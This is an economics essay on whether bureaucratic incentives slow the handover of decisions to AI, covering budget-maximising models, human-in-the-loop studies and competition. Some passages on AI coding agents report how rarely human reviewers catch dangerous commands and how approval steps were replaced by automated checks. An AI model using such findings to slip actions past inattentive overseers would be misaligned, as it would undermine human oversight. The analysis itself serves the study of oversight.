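Ministers also attributed the larger staff to new work. The Admiralty now had to administer marriage allowances and new pensions, and Hansard (1930) adds defenses against aircraft and submarines, a scientific staff, and the manufacture of torpedoes that contractors used to make. The Admiralty had an interest in these explanations, and the committee of MPs wasn't fully convinced. Press Association's *British Economies* reported that the committee thought the Admiralty could make substantial cuts without harming the navy. Some of the staff may well have been surplus, but the figures don't show whether they were there because officials wanted subordinates.

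Parkinson's surplus staff also have little effect on who decides. Official A is tempted to sign the draft unread, but he is conscientious and corrects it. If an AI system wrote the drafts and A signed them unread, the office could keep all seven officials and still hand its decisions over to AI.

### Niskanen's bureau

Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) replaced Parkinson's joke formula with a serious model, which he developed in a 1971 book. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest possible budget, because salary, reputation, power and patronage all rise with it. In the model, a passive legislature gives the bureau one sum for its whole output instead of paying by the unit, and the bureau can present this as an all-or-nothing choice. The bureau also has what Miller and Moe describe as an effective monopoly over information about its real costs. Its only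 obligation is to deliver the output it promised.

Suppose a bureau processes *Q* claims. Their total benefit to the public is *aQ* − *bQ*², so each extra claim is worth a little less than the one before, and the lowest possible cost is *cQ* + *dQ*². An efficient bureau would stop when one more claim was worth exactly what it cost:

*a* − 2*bQ* = *c* + 2*dQ*, which gives *Q* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ 2(*b* + *d*).

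The budget-maximizing head goes further. The legislature will pay up to the total benefit, so she can use the surplus from the most valuable claims to pay for others that cost more than they are worth. She stops only when the whole surplus is gone:

*aQ* − *bQ*² = *cQ* + *dQ*², which gives *Q* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *d*).

In Niskanen's numerical example, the bureau produces 167 units, twice the efficient output of about 83. The last unit costs about 158 and is worth only 33.

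The result holds only while the budget limits the bureau's output. The legislature won't pay for output the public doesn't value at all, so output can't exceed *a* ÷ 2*b*, which is 200 units here.

This upper limit matters because AI would lower *c*. If *c* fell from 75 to 50, the bureau would expand from 167 units to 200 and its budget would rise from about 19,400 to 20,000. Its head would welcome AI because it let her do more. But if *c* then fell to 25, she would gain nothing, since output and budget would stay the same. The work could be done for 15,000 and she would still receive 20,000, so she could spend the other 5,000 on people she didn't need. Niskanen warned that an analyst looking for such savings should expect no help from the bureau.

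A bureau that is short of money should therefore adopt AI willingly, and a well-funded one should show little interest. AI might also weaken bureaus' monopoly on information, which the model depends on. Niskanen thought that working out a bureau's true costs would create "an extraordinary demand for analysis". A finance ministry with access to the bureau's records could now give much of that analysis to an AI system. The ministry could also adopt one of his remedies and pay the top 5% of a bureau's staff more when they produce the same output on a smaller budget, which would raise β above zero.

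### Officials who would rather advise the minister

The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy doubted that senior officials want large budgets. In *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (1985), he criticized theories like Niskanen's for being vague about what officials value and for assuming that every bureaucracy is a hierarchy delivering a service. He later proposed a "bureau-shaping" theory, in which senior officials care most about the status and quality of their own work. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, explain that such officials prefer giving policy advice to running things. Faced with cuts, these officials turn their departments into small advisory units and pass routine work to others.

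In a welfare ministry with 4,000 claims clerks and 40 policy advisers, Niskanen's official would lose most of her budget if AI replaced the clerks and the treasury took the savings. Dunleavy's official would have fewer complaints to deal with and more time for the minister. An AI system that drafted policy options would trouble Niskanen's official less, since it would hardly affect her budget, but it would take over the work that Dunleavy's official enjoys.

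| Proposed use of AI | Niskanen's official | Dunleavy's official |
|---|---|---|
| Processes claims, and the ministry keeps the savings | Welcomes it if short of money | Welcomes it |
| Processes claims, and the treasury takes the savings | Resists | Accepts |
| Advises the minister on policy | Accepts if the budget is safe | Resists |

Dunleavy's theory gives officials a reason to defend some decisions and not just jobs, but they would still let a machine decide claims. For the person who applied, that may be the most important decision the ministry makes, so the theory may be less favorable to human influence than it sounds.

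### Does a growing agency pay its staff more?

Officials may want their agencies to grow partly because growth might raise their pay. Johnson and Libecap tested whether it does, using a sample of 15,000 white-collar federal employees in 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985. They compared each agency's growth with the rise in its salaries, allowing for differences between employees. Growth had a positive and statistically significant effect in only one of their many tests. Even in that test, an agency would have had to double in size to raise salaries by 4.4%, and the effect was no longer significant when they left out the Department of Defense.

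Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, attribute this to civil service rules, which protect most employees from changes in their agency's staff or budget. These rules should also make employees less afraid of their agency shrinking, at least while their own jobs are safe. However, the sample included ordinary employees as well as managers, so a few senior officials might have gained from growth without affecting the average.

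A second test, *The Budget-Minimizing Bureaucrat* (2002), compared the stated spending preferences of the Senior Executive Service, the top career managers in the federal government, with those of the public. The executives preferred less spending than the public did in most areas, including some that their own departments handled. This fits poorly with Niskanen's theory, though an official can sincerely think the government spends too much on farming and still fight for her own division of the agriculture department.

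These results suggest that the preference for having subordinates is weak in government too, at least where it depends on pay. But because β is also close to zero, officials gain little from automation, so even a weak preference may be enough for them to leave things as they are.

### Britain's agencies

A British reform provided a rough test of Dunleavy's theory. In 1988 the government began moving routine work from its departments to executive agencies, each with its own budget, performance targets and chief executive. By 2001, 126 agencies employed almost 60% of all civil servants (James 2003, *The Executive Agency Revolution in Whitehall*). Officials who wanted to maximize their budgets should have fought the loss of so many staff, while Dunleavy's bureau shapers should have welcomed it.

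James develops a version of Dunleavy's explanation. Ministers in the 1980s wanted senior officials to pay more attention to management. The officials passed the operations to agencies rather than give up policy work for management.

Marsh and colleagues, however, drew on interviews with 77 serving and retired senior civil servants from four departments, none of whom thought the program had originated in the civil service. Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, backed it strongly, and ministers pushed it through. Peter Kemp, who managed the program, recalled that Whitehall received the proposal "with what I can only describe as a dull thud". Officials in one department discussed making a token response so that the minister would stop pressing them. Some in the Home Office opposed giving up the prison service because they considered it central to their work and wanted to keep holding jobs there.

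Senior officials also did not gain more time for policy. More than 80% of those interviewed thought department heads now did more management, and none thought they did more policy work. One said policy had fallen from about half of his time to less than 30%, and that he welcomed the change. Much of the policy work went to officials several grades lower. A later review removed a whole layer of senior posts, and the Department of Trade and Industry lost 59 senior officials, or 27%, in two years.

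This doesn't quite refute Dunleavy. Marsh and colleagues acknowledge that senior officials may have expected more policy work and miscalculated. Officials who spent their careers serving ministers may also prefer to remember themselves as obedient. James argues that officials' actions are often better evidence of their motives than their words, and suggests checking whether those who brought about the reform chose to work in the new agencies.

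For AI, when strong political support arrives may matter more than officials' motives. In 1968 a government committee recommended moving routine work out of departments, but officials' conservatism and weak political support kept the changes small. Twenty years later, officials still had doubts, but a determined prime minister pushed the change through. Many of them told Marsh and colleagues that they felt bound to accept what an elected government insisted on. Civil servants with that attitude can slow a minister who is only mildly interested in AI, but they will eventually help one who is serious.

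The agencies may also be more willing to automate than the departments they came from. James notes that part of a chief executive's pay depended on performance, which gave the person in charge of the clerks a positive β. This would encourage automation if the target were to reduce the cost of handling claims, but might not if it were to reduce complaints.

### A quarter of a million fewer federal employees

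In 2025 the Trump administration showed how quickly political leaders can shrink a civil service. GAO (2026), Congress's auditor, counted nearly 256,000 fewer employees at 22 large agencies in January 2026 than in December 2024, a fall of more than 11%. Partnership for Public Service's *The Federal Workforce One Year into the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the federal workforce as the smallest in at least 15 years. The administration had proposed a cut of about 6% in its budget, but Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration’s Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* puts the actual cut at nearly 10% by November 2025.

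Most of the people who left were not dismissed. Bloomberg News (2025) reported that the government's personnel office counted about 317,000 departures in 2025, roughly 24,000 of them involuntary. About 154,000 employees took an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for some months, according to FedManager's *OPM Reports 317,000 Fed Departures in 2025, DoD Largest Drop in Number*. Agencies also restricted hiring. Some of the people whose departures the government calls voluntary must have expected to lose their jobs anyway.

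This method got around the managers' best defense, which is that their superiors don't know which jobs can go. The administration made its offer directly to employees, so it didn't need to find out, and a manager who wanted to keep her staff had little chance to argue. But the people who accept such an offer are not necessarily the ones an agency can spare. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, asked hundreds of former employees to come back. The Energy Department had already reversed most of its dismissals of nuclear weapons staff within days of making them.

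Courts delayed some of the cuts. In March 2025 federal judges ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of recently hired employees, and in May a judge in San Francisco blocked mass layoffs at many agencies. The Supreme Court suspended one of the reinstatement orders in April and lifted the block on layoffs in July, without deciding whether any particular agency's plan was legal. Congress went further in November, when the law that ended a government shutdown reversed the layoffs made during it. Unions and other outside groups, not managers defending their headcount, brought the main lawsuits.

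AI doesn't explain why some agencies lost more staff than others. Staff reductions ranged from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education, which the president wanted to close. If agencies had been replacing people with software, the cuts would have depended more on how much routine work each agency did than on the president's opinion of it.

The administration did use AI to help choose what to cut. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that Elon Musk's cost-cutting team had used an AI program to mark Department of Veterans Affairs contracts as dispensable, and that the program sometimes got their value badly wrong. Having AI mark contracts for cancellation is closer to handing it decisions than cutting a thousand clerks is, though officials still had to cancel the contracts.

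The 2025 cuts therefore show that a determined president can override federal managers on staffing, much as chief executives did at Block and Amazon. They are weaker evidence about the handover of work to AI, because an agency that loses a tenth of its staff may rely on AI to get through its work or may just answer letters more slowly. The agency may also have shrunk for reasons unrelated to AI, like the city governments that cut middle managers only when money ran short.

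### An AI minister and automatic tax bills

Some governments have announced a larger role for AI. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. It had begun as an assistant on the government's website, helping citizens obtain documents. Rama said that decisions on public tenders would then move to Diella step by step, and that this would free them from corruption. The presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

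Rama's reason is a version of rulers' motive for replacing officials who might become too independent. An official who steers contracts to friends has a private interest in continuing to choose who gets them, and few voters would sympathize with her. But after a system takes over the decision, people can still influence it by writing the tender criteria or choosing the contractor that maintains the software.

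The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that an AI system would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to automate all its government processes by 2027. An adviser has no formal authority, but it could gain real authority if ministers came to rely on its analysis. Automating a process can mean anything from replacing a paper form to having software decide who gets a permit. Neither announcement shows how many decisions people have stopped making.

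Governments have transferred some decisions with much less publicity. Since 2017, German law has allowed tax offices to issue assessments entirely by machine when there is no reason for an official to review the case. The software has no official title and applies rules that people wrote, so this arrangement leaves less to the machine than Rama's plan would, but no official decides what the taxpayer owes in these cases.

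To know whether a government has handed decisions to an AI system or only announced that it has, we would need to count the cases the system settled without an official assessing them. For Diella, these would be the tenders in which no person scored the bids. A government that wanted to look modern would have little reason to publish the count if it were zero, and one that feared a scandal might not publish a large count.

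### Laws that require a person

Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. A machine can calculate a fee, but an official has to judge whether hardship justifies waiving it. The rule keeps officials making the decisions where judgment matters most, even if they would all be glad to hand them over.

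The European Union's data protection law, which applies to companies as well as governments, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that another law authorizes with suitable safeguards. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The ruling may make it harder for a government office to satisfy the law by having an official sign whatever the system recommends.

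Such duties don't depend on a manager's desire for status. They still apply after the manager who valued her forty subordinates has retired, and a citizen refused a benefit can enforce them in court. They also do little to protect jobs, because a ministry could dismiss most of its 4,000 clerks and keep enough officials to review the difficult claims.

Status and law can support each other, since officials who want to keep their work have a reason to propose such rules and insist on them. But legislators can later loosen the rules. Britain kept the EU's restriction after leaving the union, then relaxed it in 2025 to let organizations automate more decisions. People affected by a significant decision can still ask for a human to intervene, but for many decisions a person now has to get involved only after someone complains.

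## Whether people kept in the loop still decide

A legal duty or a desire for status may keep a manager in charge of approving AI recommendations, but this slows the handover to AI only if she still decides something. She might examine each recommendation and reject the bad ones, or she might approve them all. Researchers have observed both behaviors in people who were allowed to overrule a computer.

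### Hiring against the test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and introduced a job test at different times in different locations. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they liked.

Workers in these jobs often leave soon after the firm has paid to train them, so the study measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it.

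The study then counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one from the same pool went unhired. A manager might do this because she learned something in the interview that the test missed, because she was mistaken, or because she prefers people who share her hobbies. Among managers with similar pools, those who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner. If managers mostly knew better than the test, those workers should have been better. Records of output per hour showed no sign that they were more productive, so the managers didn't seem to be giving up longer tenure for faster work.

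These managers had real authority and used it, but their employers would have done better if the managers had used it less. Hoffman and colleagues didn't measure whether status affected how the managers used their authority. Whatever the motive, the study gives owners a reason to restrict managers' discretion.

Choi, Forker and colleagues report in *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* that managers' judgment adds value to computer predictions, especially when a company's control systems support good decisions. For example, the finance head might override a credit recommendation more carefully if her bonus fell whenever a customer she had approved failed to pay.

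It also matters whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, had expected people and AI together to do better than either alone. In the pooled experiments, combinations tended to gain when the person was better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. A finance head's overrides could therefore help her company this year but hurt it a few years later as AI improves, even if her own judgment stays just as good.

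### Poland's three profiles

Staff at Polish job centers almost never used their right to overrule a computer system's decisions. From 2014 to 2019, the centers sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. A clerk interviewed each person using a computer, and the system scored each entry from 0 to 8 and calculated the profile, according to GISWatch, a publication on technology and human rights.

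The interview left the clerk little room for judgment. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 fixed answers. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that the system put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third profile could get the least help. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling excluded large numbers of people from job programs and deprived them of a right to appeal.

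Since the unemployed person couldn't appeal, the clerk's right to change the profile was an important safeguard. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decisions, later attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of superiors and a belief that the computer was objective.

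The rate may understate the clerks' influence, because a clerk who helped someone choose among the 22 answers affected the score before the system calculated it. It's hard to believe that the rate was low because the profiles were nearly always right, since that would mean a short questionnaire misjudged only one person in 170. The system ended after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it in 2018, in a case brought by the country's human rights commissioner, not the clerks.

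A hiring manager has to work with the person she chooses, so she has a stake in the choice and will learn whether it was a good one. The finance head is in much the same position when she approves a loan that her own department will have to collect. A Polish clerk could process hundreds of people without learning how a wrong profile had harmed any of them, and the finance head is closer to that position when she refuses credit to a customer who then goes elsewhere.

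### Green's case against relying on overseers

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks governments rely on human oversight without evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that called for it. Some required a person to make the final decision, and others required that a person be able to override the algorithm. He argued from earlier experiments that people can't reliably do either. They often follow bad recommendations and reject good ones, and explanations of how an algorithm works don't reliably help them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

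Green's second objection is that human oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt. A ministry can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing out that an official reviews every case. If the official can't catch the errors, her review doesn't protect the public, and she may take the blame for a system she didn't choose. Green would instead require an agency to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then submit this evidence to public review.

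The best evidence that people kept in the loop still decide comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

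The hotline staff didn't know about the fault. They had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for deciding when the score seemed odd. Green can accept this result, since he asks agencies for this sort of evidence. But it counts against the stronger claim that oversight is bound to be ineffective. Many of the experiments he relies on gave people little more than a short description of a stranger, which makes it hard to improve on the algorithm.

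A finance head may therefore get more authority from an independent source of information than from a right to override the system. If she still talks to customers, she can notice that the system has confused two companies with similar names, which she probably couldn't do if she read only its summaries.

### Seventy percent of the vote

Managers say they want to do more than sign off on a machine's decisions. In *Human-Machine Collaboration in Managerial Decision Making*, Haesevoets and colleagues (2021) asked managers how much weight people and machines should have in joint decisions. Acceptance rose with the human share until it reached about 70%, then leveled off. Most managers did not want to exclude the machine, but they wanted people to have the larger share.

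That study predates today's AI models, and it recorded attitudes rather than behavior. It is also unclear what 70% means in a particular decision. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay an invoice, a manager with 70% of the vote wins every disagreement, just as she would with 100%. The two opinions can be averaged when the decision is about an amount, such as how much credit to offer. If the finance head would offer $10,000 and the system recommends $20,000, a 70–30 split gives $13,000.

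But if she sees the system's number first and moves her estimate halfway toward it, to $15,000, the same split gives $16,500. That is the result she would have reached by giving her original opinion a weight of only 35%. Her original opinion could end up counting for less than half without her noticing, so a company that wants her independent judgment should record it before she sees the recommendation.

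Data on AI agents show how people divide decisions with current models outside management. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. An AI classifier listed the main decisions in each session. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

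The match with the managers' 70% is a coincidence, but it suggests that people may be content to keep the larger choices and give up most of the others. The study left out sessions that ran without human involvement, which make up a substantial part of the total. Including them would probably lower the human share.

### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code can ask for permission before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A 97% approval rate might be about right, since most individual actions are harmless, but the same people are evidently much more willing to object to a plan than to a single step.

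Anthropic also tested whether people notice a request they ought to refuse. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after at least 50 earlier requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

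The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that people are poor reviewers, because it was introducing the automated check. Still, the test measures whether people refuse when they should, which an approval rate can't.

Suppose the finance head receives 400 payment proposals a week and 1% of them are seriously wrong. If she caught 13.6% of the errors, she would stop about one bad payment every two weeks and let through the other seven. If she also refused 1% of the good proposals, she would block about eight of those in the same two weeks. Her overrides would be visible and fairly frequent, but most would be mistakes.

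Experienced users seem to supervise AI agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions or more did so in over 40%, according to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for newer users.

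Some of these users may have stopped paying attention, but the rise in interruptions suggests that many had stopped checking each step and instead watched for signs of trouble. A finance head might likewise let routine invoices through and step in when total payments to one supplier jumped, provided she noticed in time.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for individual and team subscribers, so in most new sessions they no longer have to approve each action. People had kept the formal right to refuse actions, but their careless use of it became the argument for removing them from that step.

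### Why Google's engineers still steer

People at Google remain involved in most of the work even though AI writes most of the code. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* (2026) reports that AI's share of new code had risen to 75% from 25% in October 2024, and that developers review the code. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but that humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that month that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

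This 88% reflects what the work needed, not the effect of status incentives. An engineer doesn't gain a subordinate by correcting an agent's approach. Google wants its models sooner, so it would have had good reason to let the agents finish those changes alone if they could have.

Economic evidence supports this reading. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools greatly increase how much code people write but have a smaller effect on how much software they release, because later steps still depend on people. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. A value this far below 1 means that neither can easily replace the other, and each is of limited use alone.

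A standard formula shows how strong the limit is. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* matter equally at the start, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* and *H* are both 1, output is 1. If *A* rises to 10 while *H* stays at 1, output rises to only 1.26. Even an owner with no fondness for employees would keep them in this case, and might hire more, because the amount of human work is limiting output.

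The 88% should fall as the agents improve if the engineers are there because they are useful, but if they are there for prestige, it could stay high long after their help is no longer needed. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) says that a month after the report, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps researchers design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. His remark doesn't contradict the 88%, because AI can speed up research a good deal while people still direct it.

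### Signing, vetoing, editing and setting goals

"Human involvement" covers activities that leave a person with very different amounts of control.

| What the finance head does | What she controls | What she needs for real authority |
|---|---|---|
| Signs off | Whose name is on the decision | More than the signature |
| Vetoes | Whether a proposal goes ahead | Knowledge of the case and a tolerable alternative |
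| Edits | The content of the decision | Time, and a view of her own |
| Sets goals | What the system tries to achieve | A way to tell whether it has done so |

What happens if she refuses matters because a veto only lets her say no. Suppose she thinks a customer should get $10,000 of credit, but refusing a proposal would leave the customer with nothing until next month. If she dislikes too much credit as much as too little by the same amount, she will accept any proposal up to $20,000. A system set up to increase sales could propose $19,000, and she would approve it. If her refusal instead restored last year's limit of $9,000, she would accept nothing above $11,000. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out this logic for public budgets in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. It applies to AI whenever someone else decides which proposals the system makes.

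Editing removes the problem, since she can write in $10,000 herself. The hiring managers had this kind of power, and they kept real authority though many of their choices were poor. But editing takes time, and she has little of it.

Setting goals takes less time and can shape far more decisions, but it works only if the manager understands the task well enough to recognize a bad result. In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Novices achieved success that could be verified from the record in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. Most of the benefit came from having a working knowledge of the subject, which is encouraging for managers, who are rarely the leading experts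 in their departments.

Some goals leave the important choice to the system. If the finance head asks it to reduce unpaid bills by a tenth, it could remind customers sooner or refuse credit to every new business in town. She set the goal either way, but she decides whether new businesses get credit only if she considered them beforehand or checks how the system met the target.

### When status leads to judgment

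A manager who cares about her standing will consider how an override would look. Suppose she thinks a recommendation is wrong with probability *p*. If she overrides it and is right, her reputation gains *g*. If she is wrong, it loses *l*. Assume that following the system leaves her reputation unchanged, because colleagues blame the system for its own mistakes. She then overrides it only if

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *l*, which means *p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*).

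If a failed override hurts her three times as much as a successful one helps her, she will override only when she is more than 75% sure the recommendation is wrong. She will therefore approve many recommendations she thinks are probably wrong. The Polish clerks who feared their superiors were in roughly this position. If colleagues admire bold judgment and soon forget mistakes, so that *g* is three times *l*, she will override whenever she is more than 25% sure the recommendation is wrong, and will reject many that are probably right, as the hiring managers may have done.

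If both kinds of error cost the company the same, it would want her to override at 50%. It could move her toward that threshold by reviewing a sample of the cases she approved along with the ones she changed, so that she also answers for mistakes she let through. Her concern for her reputation then helps the company, but she still has to know enough to estimate *p*.

The formula doesn't include the number of people under her. A manager who wants only a large staff has no reason to look closely at what she signs, and she may sign quickly to avoid drawing attention to how little her staff now do. But she has a reason to find them work. Properly reviewing all 400 proposals takes 100 hours a week, which two or three full-time clerks could manage. If she gave them that job to justify their posts, and they knew the customers well enough to spot errors, her desire for a large staff would put people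 back in control of decisions she had no time for herself.

If the clerks caught expensive mistakes, her owner could keep them because they saved him money. If they approved 97% of the proposals and missed most of the bad ones, he would have the same reason to replace them that Anthropic had to replace its users' approvals with an automated check.

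## How long a delay could last

A company that keeps people in decisions for its managers' sake has higher costs than its rivals. The delay lasts until the company fails, is sold or drops the practice. Badly run companies often survive for years, but there is also evidence that competition makes managers less likely to indulge such preferences. How long a reluctant finance head could keep her staff in decisions depends on which effect is stronger, and the value of that delay depends on how AI develops in the meantime.

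### Weak companies that survive

Companies in the same industry differ greatly in how efficiently they work. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reviews the evidence on total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labor, capital and materials used. Within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile makes, on average, 1.92 times as much from the same inputs as a plant at the 10th. In China and India, the average ratio is above five.

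One reluctant department costs a company little compared with the differences in productivity between plants. The finance head's refusal wastes 0.5% of her company's sales, while a plant at the 10th percentile makes about 48% less than one at the 90th. If plants that far behind can stay in business, so can a company with some surplus invoice clerks.

These gaps partly close. Syverson reports that a producer typically keeps 60% to 80% of its advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At 70%, about half of a gap remains after two years and a sixth after five. A company that kept refusing AI would have a disadvantage that didn't fade, so it might do worse than a typical weak company.

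The productivity gaps also reflect more than bad management. When Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, adjusted for worker quality in eight Danish industries, the productivity ratio between firms at the 90th and 10th percentiles fell from 3.27 to 2.68, so most of the difference remained. Syverson writes that more productive businesses are more likely to survive in nearly every country and period economists have studied.

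A company can even fail to make an improvement that would pay for itself within a year. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms. Productivity rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and inventories fell. Within three years the firms had opened more plants. Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms had not adopted better management practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Competition had not driven these firms out of business because better firms were short of managerial time and couldn't easily expand.

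Both protections look weaker against AI. Vendors are eager to demonstrate their systems, and a chief executive can try one himself. If a shortage of managers keeps good companies small, AI that can manage would let them grow. A finance head who wants to keep her forty staff has a different reason to refuse. She may already know that the system works, so a demonstration would not change her mind, though it might persuade the company's owner.

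### Competition before anyone goes bankrupt

Competition can change how managers behave long before it drives their companies out of business. Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does corporate governance matter in competitive industries?*, studied the same state laws against hostile takeovers as earlier research suggesting that executives prefer a quiet life. After the laws passed, operating performance fell significantly in noncompetitive industries but did not change significantly in competitive ones. Karpoff and Wittry's doubts about research based on these laws apply here too.

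The managers in competitive industries had just gained the same protection from takeover, but they apparently kept working hard without their companies having to fail first. The finance head could therefore lose her argument in a single budget meeting, even if rivals would need decades to take her company's customers.

In *Corporate Governance, Product Market Competition, and Equity Prices*, Giroud and Mueller found a similar pattern among companies with weak governance, where shareholders have little control over managers. These companies had lower stock returns and worse operating performance, but only in noncompetitive industries. Their labor productivity was lower, as one would expect if they employed surplus staff. They also made more acquisitions that reduced the companies' value, which looks more like empire building than a desire for a quiet life.

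Resistance to AI should last longest at companies with few competitors and weak shareholders. But activist hedge funds, which buy shares to press for changes, were more likely to target companies with weak governance in noncompetitive industries. A fund manager looking for savings could easily make a case against a finance department that costs $2.5 million a year more than it needs to.

### How fast rivals take over

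A simple model gives a sense of the years involved. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an industry contains hold-outs and automated companies, and no company changes sides. If hold-outs produce 90% of the industry's output, the odds that a unit of output comes from one of them are 9 to 1. These odds fall over time:

odds after *t* years = starting odds × exp(−*kgt*).

Here *g* is the automated companies' productivity advantage, expressed as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.1 means about 11% more output from the same inputs, 0.5 means 65% more, and 2 means 7.4 times as much. *k* measures how strongly growth responds to that advantage. If *k* is 1, automated companies with an advantage of 0.1 grow about ten percentage points a year faster.

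For the hold-outs' share to fall from 90% to 10%, the odds have to fall from 9 to 1/9, which is a factor of 81. The time this takes is

*t* = ln 81 ÷ *kg*, or about 4.4 ÷ *kg*.

With *k* at 1, it takes 44 years if *g* is 0.1, 8.8 years if *g* is 0.5, and 2.2 years if *g* is 2. A rival that automated only its finance department would have an advantage (*g*) of about 0.005 and would need nearly 900 years.

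Real companies respond much less strongly than this. In *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) measured how much faster more productive American manufacturing plants added jobs. A plant one standard deviation above its industry's average in productivity made about 45% to 50% more from the same inputs. Its employment grew 3 to 16 percentage points faster over the next year, depending on the period, industry and age of the company. Dividing the differences in growth by those in productivity gives a *k* between about 0.08 and 0.4.

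Plants of young high-tech companies in the 1990s are at the top of that range, and plants of mature high-tech companies after 2000 are at the bottom. The response roughly halved between those periods for plants of both young and mature high-tech companies. In the journal version of the study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) also found that employment had become less responsive to productivity. This was probably because adjusting had become harder or more expensive for companies. Low-productivity plants also became more likely to survive.

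The estimate from American retailing is similar and covers a longer period. Decker and colleagues mention that companies with a single store had half of the sector's sales and employment in 1977 and a third in 2007. They lost ground almost entirely to large national chains, which were about 35% more productive. The odds fell by half in thirty years, which implies a *k* of about 0.08. Many small shops presumably had a good location or loyal customers, but so will many companies that are slow to adopt AI.

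AI could raise *k* for several reasons. The productivity gaps in the manufacturing data tended to fade, and companies should invest more if they expect an advantage from AI to last. The data also track employment, but an automated company could expand by renting computers without hiring anyone. Finally, the data cover only existing plants, so they leave out founders who enter the industry with no clerks.

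The model also assumes that hold-outs shrink smoothly, but a real company can run out of money. A rival that had automated three-quarters of its jobs could cut prices by 25%. If the finance head's company had to match that cut and sold as much as before, it would lose $100 million a year. It would have to automate or close well before its market share fell near zero under the formula.

However, the shortest times are hard to believe for companies that do physical work. At *k* = 1 and *g* = 2, the ratio of the automated companies' output to the hold-outs' would rise more than sevenfold every year. A software company might manage that for a while, but a company that needs factories, permits and trained electricians would not.

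### Companies that change their minds

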